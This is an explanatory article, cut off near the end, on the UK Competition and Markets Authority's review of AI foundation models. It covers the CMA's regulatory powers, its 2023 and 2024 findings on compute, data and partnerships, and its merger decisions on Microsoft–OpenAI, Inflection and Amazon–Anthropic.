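# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's review of AI foundation models

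## What the CMA is and what it can do about AI

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's principal competition and consumer protection authority, a government department that no minister runs. Its staff work across every sector of the economy, reviewing mergers, studying markets that seem to work badly and acting against firms that break competition or consumer law. According to the CMA's *Chief Executive* page, Sarah Cardell, a competition lawyer, joined as general counsel in 2013, served as interim head for five months and has been chief executive since 19 December 2022.

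On 4 May 2023 the CMA opened a review of AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In an update on its AI strategy, the CMA (2024) said its staff had identified these models in 2022 as a possible source of competition and consumer risks. They did so through horizon scanning, a search for technologies that might later cause trouble in markets. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

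The launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), opens with a foreword by Cardell and Marcus Bokkerink, who was then the CMA's chair. They wrote that the arrival of the internet and the smartphone had shown how a burst of new companies can give way to concentrated market power if nobody secures competition and consumer protection early on. The review would therefore look at competition among model developers, the models' effect on other markets such as search, and the risks to consumers. It would leave to other authorities or ministers the questions of artificial general intelligence, AI alignment, jobs, copyright and data protection, along with detailed assessment of how companies design and make chips.

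### Foundation models and their value chain

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT, both from 2018, were early examples. During training, software splits text into small units called tokens, and the model learns the statistical relationships between them. The trained model can then answer questions, draft letters or write code, which means many products can depend on one model.

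The value chain is the series of steps from the inputs (chips, data, staff) through model development to the products people use. One example is Copilot, the chatbot inside Microsoft's office software, as it stood when the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The chain starts with specialised chips in Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI used the computing power of those chips, or compute, to train its GPT models on large quantities of text. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* describes how Microsoft put the technology into Copilot and into Azure OpenAI Service, through which other businesses can use the models. An office worker who asks Copilot to shorten a report is at the end of the chain and deals only with Microsoft.

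Microsoft was thus OpenAI's supplier, investor and customer at once. In April 2024 the CMA mapped five large technology firms across nine parts of the AI supply chain, from compute to office software. Google was active in eight parts, Microsoft in seven, Amazon in four, and Apple and Meta in three each. A firm active in so many parts might limit the compute it supplies to developers whose models compete with its own, or steer its office software customers away from a rival's chatbot. This is called foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by denying or limiting their access to an input or to customers.

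The CMA has four main tools that bear on such a firm. (It can also enforce the general prohibitions on anti-competitive behaviour, but those play little part in this story.)

### Market review

The review that began in May 2023 is the mildest of the four. The CMA can start such a review on its own initiative, without suspecting that anyone has broken the law. It planned to gather evidence from existing research, meetings and short information requests to AI laboratories, suppliers of compute and data, investors and customers. Anyone else could write in until 2 June 2023. The CMA's launch document sets no penalty for a company that declines to answer.

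A review also cannot impose orders. It ends in a report, which the CMA can follow with recommendations to government, guidance to businesses or a closer look at a particular issue. Companies still had reason to answer carefully, because the CMA reserved the right to use the information in its competition and consumer work. A market investigation, such as the one the CMA was conducting into cloud services in 2024, is a separate and more intensive procedure in which a group of independent experts makes the decisions.

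### Merger control

UK merger law matters for AI because it covers much more than takeovers. It can apply to partnerships, meaning investment, supply or licensing arrangements between a large technology firm and an AI developer that stop short of a takeover.

A merger case starts when the companies notify the CMA of a deal, or when the CMA calls in a deal that nobody has notified. In phase 1 the CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition", the harm it must find before it can block a merger or attach conditions. If there is, it must normally send the case to phase 2, unless the companies offer undertakings that deal with the problem. In phase 2 a group of independent experts takes over and applies a stricter standard, whether that harm is more than 50% likely. *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's current guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, sets out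 both standards. At either stage the CMA can demand companies' internal documents and fine those that fail to comply. Ministers have no say in the competition decision.

The CMA can review a deal only if it meets the legal definition of a "relevant merger situation". Two enterprises must cease to be distinct, the deal must pass one of the jurisdiction tests, and the CMA must act within the time limit.

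Enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or control. The term "enterprise" is broad enough that a group of employees with their know-how may qualify, though bare assets usually do not. There are three levels of control.

Material influence, the lowest level of control, is the ability to materially influence a company's commercial policy, for instance its budget, business plan or choice of senior managers. The investor does not need to have used that ability. Holding more than 25% of the votes in a UK company is usually enough, because it lets the investor block special resolutions, which companies often need for major decisions. If the stake is smaller, the CMA looks for other sources of influence, such as board seats or a supply contract that makes the company depend on the investor for an input it cannot easily buy elsewhere. Compute can be such an input, and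 the CMA now cites its own AI cases on this point. Dependence counts only if it gives the investor influence over strategic decisions.

De facto control is the ability to determine a company's commercial policy without owning a majority. An investor might have it by controlling more than half of the votes actually cast at shareholder meetings. The CMA concedes that there is no "bright line" between the factors that point to material influence and those that point to de facto control. This leaves it considerable room for judgement when a developer relies on one large backer.

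The top level, a controlling interest, generally means more than 50% of the voting rights.

Each move up a level of control can create a new relevant merger situation. An investor that already has material influence can invest more and sign more contracts without creating one, if it stays below de facto control. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains why the Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry depended on whether Microsoft had reached de facto control.

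The CMA can review a deal that meets any one of the jurisdiction tests, which exclude small or purely foreign deals. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the tests from 1 January 2025.

| Test | Before 1 January 2025 | Since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
| Share of supply | The parties together supply or buy at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and the deal increases that share | The same, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million |
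| Hybrid | No such test | One party supplies or buys at least 33% of some product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and another party has a link to the UK |

A young AI developer may have very little UK turnover, so the turnover test will often miss it. The share of supply test is more flexible because the CMA can choose the product or service and the measure it uses. But the two companies must overlap in some way, and a cloud provider and a model developer may not. The hybrid test does not require an overlap, so it can catch deals between companies at different levels of a supply chain (Privacy World, 2025). The government now wants to make the share of supply test less open-ended, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill.

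The CMA can review a deal before or after it completes, but after completion it has four months to refer the deal to phase 2, unless circumstances allow an extension. If the parties kept the deal quiet, the four months run from the day it became public or the day the CMA learned of it, whichever came first. This rule is awkward to apply to a partnership that grows contract by contract over several years, because it relies on a single starting date.

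### The digital markets regime

The CMA can use its merger powers only when companies make a deal, and an already powerful company may add a chatbot to a product it has sold for decades without ever making one. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to regulate such companies under another part of the 2024 Act by designating them as having strategic market status (SMS).

The CMA starts the process by opening an investigation into a particular digital activity, such as search. It has nine months to decide and must consult the public first. Only firms with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide are eligible. The firm must also have substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and hold a position of strategic significance there. For Google's search engine, the CMA's evidence of market power included a share of more than 90% among traditional search providers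 for at least 15 years. As evidence of strategic significance, the CMA pointed to the many businesses that reach their customers through search.

The CMA can use information notices to require evidence from the firm and from others. For its inquiry into Microsoft's office and other business software, it also hired a research agency to study how customers choose their software and whether they can switch, according to its case page, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). It can also observe a designated firm's systems and, where appropriate, test them. That power could matter a good deal with AI products, because outsiders cannot easily tell why a system ranks or recommends one thing above another.

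Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no rules of conduct by itself. It allows the CMA to write conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the firm must behave in that activity. The CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026), a consultation on the first such rules for Google, gives the three purposes that a requirement may serve:

- fair dealing, so that the firm treats users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms;
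- open choices, so that users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of others;
- trust and transparency, so that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it.

"Users" includes businesses. The CMA must consult on each requirement and consider the likely benefit to consumers. It must also show that the requirement is proportionate, which means, among other things, that it works and is no more onerous than necessary. The CMA sometimes accepts voluntary promises from a designated firm instead. These lack the legal force of a conduct requirement, as Kennedys, in *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026), observed of promises that Apple and Google made about their mobile platforms.

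The regime applies to an AI product or feature only if it forms part of an activity for which the CMA has designated the firm, however powerful the technology is.

### Consumer law

Consumer law applies to businesses of any size, whether or not they have market power, so it covers a start-up's chatbot as well as Google's. Businesses must give people clear information about their products, must not mislead them or omit key information, and must use fair terms. When Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded the same day with a reminder that these rules cover AI agents like any other product.

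Until April 2025 the CMA had to go to court to establish that a firm had broken these rules. Under the 2024 Act it can now decide this itself, fine the firm and order it to compensate its customers. It opens cases based on complaints or its own intelligence, and can require the business to hand over information. By October 2026 it had opened 20 investigations under the new powers. Emma Cochrane, who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that in the preceding six months the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. Most of the cases concern matters such as hidden charges and fake reviews, but one, opened in July 2026, concerns what Microsoft told subscribers when it added Copilot to their office software.

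### Timeline

- 4 May 2023: the CMA launches its review of foundation models.
- September 2023: it publishes its first report and proposes a set of principles.
- 11 April 2024: it publishes an update and revises the principles.
- 4 September 2024: it decides the merger case on Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI developer Inflection.
- 1 January 2025: the digital markets regime and the new merger thresholds take effect.
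- 5 March 2025: the CMA decides that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI does not qualify for a merger investigation.
- 10 October 2025: it gives Google strategic market status in general search.
- 13 February 2027: deadline for the decision on Microsoft's business software. The CMA opened that investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed designation on 16 October 2026.

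## What the market review found in 2023 and 2024

The CMA published its first report on foundation models on 18 September 2023, four and a half months after launching the review. By then its staff had heard from more than 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that build models into their products, consumer and industry organisations, and academics. They also drew on public information and recent AI research.

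The report covers competition among developers, the effect of their models on other markets, and consumer protection. For each, the CMA described a good outcome, a bad outcome, and the factors that might push the market towards either. It called the outcomes "stylised" and did not claim that any of them would happen.

### What the CMA counted

The CMA counted 160 foundation models, using a public database at Stanford University as it stood on 16 August 2023. Of these, 68 were open, meaning that anyone could freely obtain the trained model. Developers had not released another 60. A further 31 offered limited access, for example through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. The remaining model, an audio model called Bark, had no access type listed. Google had 38 models on the list, OpenAI 18, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind 13.

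These numbers are weak evidence of who was ahead. Many of the models were prototypes that might never earn money, and the CMA found no systematic figures on usage, user numbers or revenue. It therefore could not work out market shares, the normal starting point for a competition inquiry. The policy journal InterMEDIA criticised the report as "optimistically equivocal" about the chance of a monopoly. That is a fair description of the tone, but the CMA had little data to justify a firmer view.

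### Compute, data, staff and funding

The CMA worried most about compute and data. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large, general body of data, is particularly expensive. The CMA cited estimates of about $4 million in compute for Meta's LLaMA and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, a much larger model by Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4.

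Most developers rent this compute from a cloud provider. Renting on demand may be prohibitively expensive, and the chips may not be available. Developers who commit for one or three years pay less, but they may have to wait six to nine months. A partnership with the provider gives them lower rates and higher priority, and some stakeholders called such a partnership "critically important". Only a few developers had secured one, typically with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Smaller companies feared that larger ones would always be served first. None of the three big providers offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK, which is a problem for anyone there training a model on personal data that they may not be allowed to store abroad.

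By 2023, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had pre-trained well-known models entirely on freely available data. But researchers thought developers might run out of high-quality public text within three years, and sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to charge for access. If private data becomes necessary, companies that already own a lot of it will have an advantage. Search engine companies also have an advantage with public data, because website owners who want to appear in their results are less likely to block their crawlers. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the standard of a search index would cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers can also train on text generated by other models, but two studies had found that this can irreversibly degrade the new model.

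Skilled staff were scarce, partly because people can learn large-scale pre-training only where the hardware exists, mostly in industry. In 2021 industry hired 65% of new AI PhDs, up from 41% in 2011. Money was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Mistral AI, a French start-up, raised $113 million when it was four weeks old, but the CMA was unsure whether such funding would let small developers grow over the long term.

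### Open models

Open models matter to competition because developers can fine-tune them instead of pre-training their own. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. After Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, a research group called LMSYS built a chatbot, Vicuna, on top of it in less than three weeks. The fine-tuning cost about $300. LMSYS estimated that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but it used GPT-4 as the judge and called the evaluation "non-scientific".

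Somebody still has to pay to develop the original model. One prominent contributor of open models told the CMA that it intended to stop developing them. Licences can also restrict how open models are used. Meta, for example, required any service with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for Llama 2. A company might also release open models to attract developers, then close later versions once those developers depend on it. The CMA wanted the most advanced models to include both open and closed ones, though it accepted that criminals can misuse open models more easily.

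### False information and fraud

Foundation models sometimes produce convincing but false statements, known as hallucinations. The CMA heard that hallucinations stem from the fundamental way the technology works and that developers were unlikely to eliminate them. Consumers may not notice the errors, or even know that a model wrote what they are reading. If they are harmed, they may struggle to find out which of several companies is responsible, and companies that escape responsibility have less reason to improve their products.

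The CMA also expected models to make some existing frauds cheaper and more convincing. Research had found that they could write phishing emails with a high success rate. These emails trick people into giving away personal information or money. In a study of deepfakes (realistic fake images) of faces, people spotted the fakes 42–77% of the time but rated their confidence at 73–85%. The evidence on fake reviews was weaker. The CMA did not know whether fraudsters would use models to write them, and thought models might also help detect them. It knew of no provider that was inserting advertising into a model's answers, but warned that this could happen and could break consumer law.

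### The open questions

According to the CMA, competition among developers would depend on six questions:

- Will developers need private data? If only a few firms can get the best of it, others will fall behind, unless data owners sell to everyone on fair terms.
- Will models keep getting larger? Larger models had generally performed better, but if that continues, only firms with a great deal of compute may be able to build them.
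- Will one model do almost everything? A few general models could then replace many specialised ones, and developers would have less reason to innovate.
- Do products need the best model available? A small model can sort customer reviews perfectly well, so cheaper models may find plenty of buyers.
- Will large companies and early movers keep their lead? They have brand recognition and feedback from users, but latecomers can learn from their mistakes and build on open models.
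- Will open models remain competitive? This depends on funding, on licences and on how fast closed models improve.

The CMA also considered the markets where people use the models. Businesses told it in 2023 that they could switch between models fairly easily, but switching might become harder. For example, if an assistant has learned someone's writing style from years of email and documents, a rival would have to start from scratch. Competition would depend partly on whether customers can take their data with them, and partly on whether firms that own several parts of the value chain have an incentive to shut out rivals. The outcome for consumers would depend on whether models become more accurate, and whether people understand what they are using and can get redress.

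### The principles

The CMA proposed seven principles with the report. Its press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, describes each in one line. In April 2024 the CMA confirmed six.

| Principle proposed in 2023 | What it asks of firms | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Do not unnecessarily restrict developers' access to key inputs | Confirmed |
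| Diversity | Keep a range of business models going, both open and closed | Confirmed |
| Choice | Leave businesses enough options to decide how they use models | Confirmed |
| Flexibility | Let customers switch models or use several at once | No longer a separate principle |
| Fair dealing | Do not behave anti-competitively, for example by favouring your own products or forcing customers to take two products together | Confirmed |
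| Transparency | Tell consumers and businesses about the risks and limits of what models produce | Confirmed |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the output that consumers receive | Confirmed |

Flexibility had overlapped with choice from the start. In 2023 the CMA discussed both under one heading, "Effective choice and the ability to switch".

The principles are not law, so the CMA cannot fine a company just for ignoring one. Companies must still obey competition and consumer law, which may already prohibit some of the conduct that the principles discourage. The diversity principle is hard to imagine as a rule for a single company because it describes a whole market. The CMA said that the principles would inform its approach to AI, including under the digital markets regime, where conduct requirements now serve similar purposes.

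### From "curious" to "real concerns"

After the first report, the CMA invited written comments and met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss it. It also held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, and spoke to about 20 stakeholders in early 2024 about changes in the market. It published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer one, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), five days later.

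Cardell presented the update in a speech in Washington. She said the CMA had been "curious" when it began the review and now had "real concerns". She was worried that a few technology firms, already powerful in other digital markets, were becoming active at every level of the value chain, directly and through partners. The CMA feared that AI might develop like earlier digital markets, in which the winner took nearly everything. She did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

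*Oops AI did it again*, by the law firm Linklaters, questioned why the CMA's tone had become sterner when so many new models from so many companies looked like competition working very well. The objection has some merit, but all those developers could still depend on the same few suppliers of compute and the same few companies to reach customers.

### The three risks

The update set out three connected risks, beginning with control of critical inputs. A cloud provider that develops its own models could shut out a rival developer by refusing it chips, charging it more or serving it last. The rival would then train a weaker model, or train it later, and the provider would face less competition. In 2024 developers still got their compute mainly through the cloud, and the press reported waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chips. The evidence showed that developers depended on scarce supplies,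 but not that a provider had deliberately restricted a rival's supply.

The CMA's next concern was the markets through which models reach users. A company with a popular search engine, phone operating system or office suite can build in its own model and make it the easiest one to use. Customers may then never try a rival's better model, leaving the rival with fewer users and less income to spend on its next version. By April 2024 Microsoft had put Copilot into products from Bing to Office, and Google had put its Gemini models into Workspace, its office suite. Adoption was still at an early stage, though. An official survey found that only 15% of UK businesses used any of the AI technologies it asked about, rising to 46% of those with at least 250 staff. The CMA suggested office software and mobile ecosystems as priorities for its new digital markets powers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's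 *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models*.

Partnerships could make both problems worse. A developer that might have challenged a large firm instead takes the firm's money, trains on its chips and sells through its platform. The large firm gains a share in the developer's success and perhaps some influence over its plans. The CMA said it was watching for firms that might use such deals to "quash competitive threats".

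### More than 90 partnerships

In its update, the CMA used public sources to count more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments since 2019 involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It looked for links between these six firms and companies that develop foundation models, use them in products, or supply data or software tools for them. A relationship counted as a partnership if either company had publicly called it a "partnership" or "collaboration". Investments had to involve cash, so cloud computing credits did not count as investments. The CMA left out several of Apple's AI investments because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models.

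The deals counted vary widely, from Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI to Google's data deal with Reddit and a start-up programme that Meta runs with two smaller companies. Most do not appear to have given the large firm a stake of 50% or more. Often several of the six firms had backed the same developer, which may limit the influence of any one of them.

None of this shows whether a deal harmed competition. To establish that, the CMA would need to know the contract's terms, whether the developer could go elsewhere, and what it would have done without the deal. The CMA said it must assess each partnership "on its individual facts and merits", as Pinsent Masons noted. It had already begun to examine some under merger law.

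### What the industry said

The case for partnerships is strong, and the CMA accepted much of it. A young developer can get scarce chips, bring its model to market sooner and reach more customers. The cloud provider learns how developers use its hardware and can improve it. Stability AI, for example, was using Amazon's Trainium chips for its next models. Amazon also sells other developers' models alongside its own on its Bedrock platform, which gives customers more choice. But a developer that gets cheap compute from one provider may become dependent on it and find it hard to leave.

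Stakeholders also told the CMA that developers were working on smaller models, even though the largest ones kept growing. Compute is expensive and many tasks do not need the most capable model. Some of the smaller models could run on a laptop without the cloud. Some stakeholders blamed the shortage of advanced chips partly on limited manufacturing capacity, and some thought new products from Nvidia's rivals could increase competition.

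Stakeholders disagreed about how much a large user base helps a developer improve its models. One argued in 2023 that a model's performance is essentially fixed once its training ends, so extra users do not immediately improve it. But a company with many users told the CMA that it had not yet seen diminishing returns from user feedback, which developers can use to train later versions.

In 2025, Open Loop, a policy programme run by Meta, published *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*. Meta has an obvious interest in the matter. The report identified a lack of clarity about how regulations interact as an obstacle for UK organisations. It also listed access to compute, data and skilled labour as a challenge, much as the CMA had in 2023.

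### Did open models keep pace, and did scale shut out entrants?

The technical report contains early evidence on both questions. It is the last entry in the CMA's timetable for the review, so its evidence dates from spring 2024 and cannot settle either question for late 2026.

By then the Stanford database listed more than 330 models, over 120 of them released since September 2023. Adding 120 to the earlier 160 gives only 280, so Stanford had probably also added older models. Of the new models, 52 were open and 21 were closed or limited, which leaves dozens unclassified.

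Open models had not caught up with the best closed models. Mistral's open Mixtral 8x7B reportedly rivalled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-4. Many people still considered GPT-4 the leading model, and its strongest challengers, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3, were closed too. Most of these comparisons came from the developers, who can choose tests that favour their own models.

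The evidence on scale was mixed. Microsoft reported that Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), beat a Llama 2 model about 26 times its size on certain tests of coding and reasoning. Other developers saved compute by using only part of a large model for each task. But demand for compute kept growing among developers of the most advanced models. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, with far more compute than its predecessors had used, and Meta planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024.

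New companies could still enter the market. Mistral had raised roughly $415 million more, and Anthropic said that Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 on a range of tests. But Microsoft had also invested in Mistral, and Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with compute.

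## What the merger cases found about AI partnerships

Between May 2024 and March 2025 the CMA decided five merger cases on arrangements between large technology firms and AI developers. Because the CMA could draw on the companies' internal documents, the cases are better evidence of how a partnership works in practice than the market review is. The CMA did not send any of the five to phase 2, and it considered harm to competition in only one.

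| Case | Decided | Question on which the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Did Microsoft gain material influence? |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Was there a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition? |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did the deal meet the turnover test or the share of supply test? |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google gain material influence? |
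| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Did Microsoft move from material influence to de facto control? |

The CMA's answer was no each time.

### Why the CMA looked at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. By the time of the decision, it had invested more than $13 billion and was the largest investor. But Microsoft did not run OpenAI. A non-profit organisation controlled the company, which capped its investors' returns.

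On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him to lead a new AI laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft said publicly that it would hire any who wanted to come. On the evening of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

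The CMA suspected that Microsoft had gained the power to decide how OpenAI was run, and on 8 December it invited comments on the partnership. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), explains its concern that Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models, which many people regarded as the best available, from competing cloud providers or from companies whose office software competed with its own. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for companies trying to sell AI computing power in competition with Microsoft, and the two companies' models and chatbots overlapped.

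### Influence that was too old to review

The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the four-month limit for a phase 2 referral had long passed. In 2019 CMA staff had seen no reason to investigate, because the AI sector was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its latest agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and the new agreements did not change that.

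By the end of 2023, the CMA had jurisdiction only if Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control. Microsoft's admission did it little harm, because the CMA could no longer act on what it had admitted.

### The evidence on Microsoft's hold over OpenAI

Microsoft had few formal governance rights over OpenAI. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had no seat on the board. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024. Internal documents, however, showed the CMA that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.

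The documents from November 2023 did not support the suspicion that had started the case. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Afterwards it dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff, and hardly at all with the board. It influenced the choice of new directors only through Altman, and its influence was not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition themselves. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them.

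OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money during the inquiry. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and banks gave it a $4.4 billion credit facility. The non-profit's board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent.

Supplying compute gave Microsoft more influence over OpenAI. For years OpenAI could get compute only from Microsoft, while its needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft could therefore put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other cloud providers. The published decision omits the details of that conduct.

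On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced looser terms for supplying OpenAI with compute. Microsoft would now have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This made the Stargate Project possible, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, and the CMA still thought that compute gave Microsoft a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

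The last source of influence was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included anything relating to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could also use the technology, subject to several restrictions. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product using OpenAI's API instead. But OpenAI did agree a deal with Apple to bring ChatGPT to Apple's devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. Microsoft also pointed to ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 and aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

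### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop. In September 2024 it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers".

By then OpenAI wanted more freedom to buy compute and was planning to restructure. It told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if a regulator put pressure on Microsoft. That is a reason to treat its second account with as much caution as the first. The CMA could check both accounts against the companies' internal documents.

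### High influence, no control

In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found other investors, obtained compute elsewhere and pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to the recent changes on compute. Its finding applies to the partnership as it stood in early 2025. It is hard to know how the case would have ended a year earlier, when Microsoft's exclusivity was intact.

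Without a change of control, there was no relevant merger situation, so the CMA did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It stated that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise", so headlines that called the partnership "cleared" overstated the decision.

### When hiring a team counts as a merger

The Inflection case shows how far the CMA's jurisdiction extends. Inflection was a start-up with its own models and a chatbot called Pi, designed to be a friendly companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, without buying the company. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring.

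Microsoft argued that there was no merger. Employees had resigned and accepted individual job offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and was free to license its technology to others. In Microsoft's view, it had acquired "bare assets", which any employer can obtain on the open market.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejects this argument. AI technology becomes outdated quickly, so the people who develop it are the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a working team with shared know-how and projects under way, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people one at a time. It had also agreed the waiver before making the job offers. The CMA considered that the team and its know-how alone would have been enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence strengthened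 the case. This approach is sensible for a business whose main asset is its staff, because a narrower reading would let a large firm effectively take over a start-up while avoiding merger control.

The CMA still had to establish jurisdiction. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share of supply test, measuring visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%. Inflection's Pi contributed 0–5 percentage points of that, and ChatGPT made up almost all of the rest. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although the CMA could no longer review that influence in its own right. Without ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi would have had at most 10%, well short of the 25% required for jurisdiction.

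The measure was rough because it left out visits through apps and covered 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected. The CMA considered it good enough for a jurisdiction test, but looked at much more evidence when it assessed competition.

The CMA found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was only tenth among the 14 chatbots and, unlike many rivals, had not increased or sustained its user numbers. Competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had looked at them found anything that made them more attractive than more established alternatives.

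### Amazon, Anthropic and the arithmetic of jurisdiction

Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes convertible into non-voting shares. Its cloud business became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to offer its models on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon also obtained rights to be consulted and to advise on significant business issues.

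The turnover test concerns only the target, so Amazon's worldwide turnover of $575 billion in 2023 was irrelevant. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) withholds Anthropic's exact UK turnover but confirms that it did not exceed the £70 million threshold then in force.

The share of supply test took more work to assess. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon supplied 40% of cloud computing in the UK and Anthropic none. Their combined share would be well above 25%, but the deal would not have increased it, so the test would not be met. Both companies supplied foundation models, but if Anthropic had 10% of that supply and Amazon 2%, the deal would increase the share only to 12%. The CMA tried various ways of describing and measuring what the two companies supplied, and found none that met the test.

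The CCIA (2024), a technology trade association whose members include Amazon, had predicted this. It argued that the companies overlapped only in developing models, where the CMA had identified over 300 competitors. The CCIA's conclusion was right, but that number seems to come from the CMA's count of models, many of which shared a developer, so it overstates the competition.

The CMA did not decide in 2024 whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal failed both tests. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether a $4 billion investment, a cloud contract and consultation rights amount to material influence. The newer hybrid test might produce a different result, because Amazon's hypothetical 40% share of cloud computing would meet its share requirement even if the companies' activities did not overlap. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

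### Mistral and Google's stake in Anthropic

Microsoft invested only €15 million in Mistral, through bonds that would convert to less than 1% of its shares. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral, because Mistral got most of its compute from other suppliers and also sold its models through other platforms.

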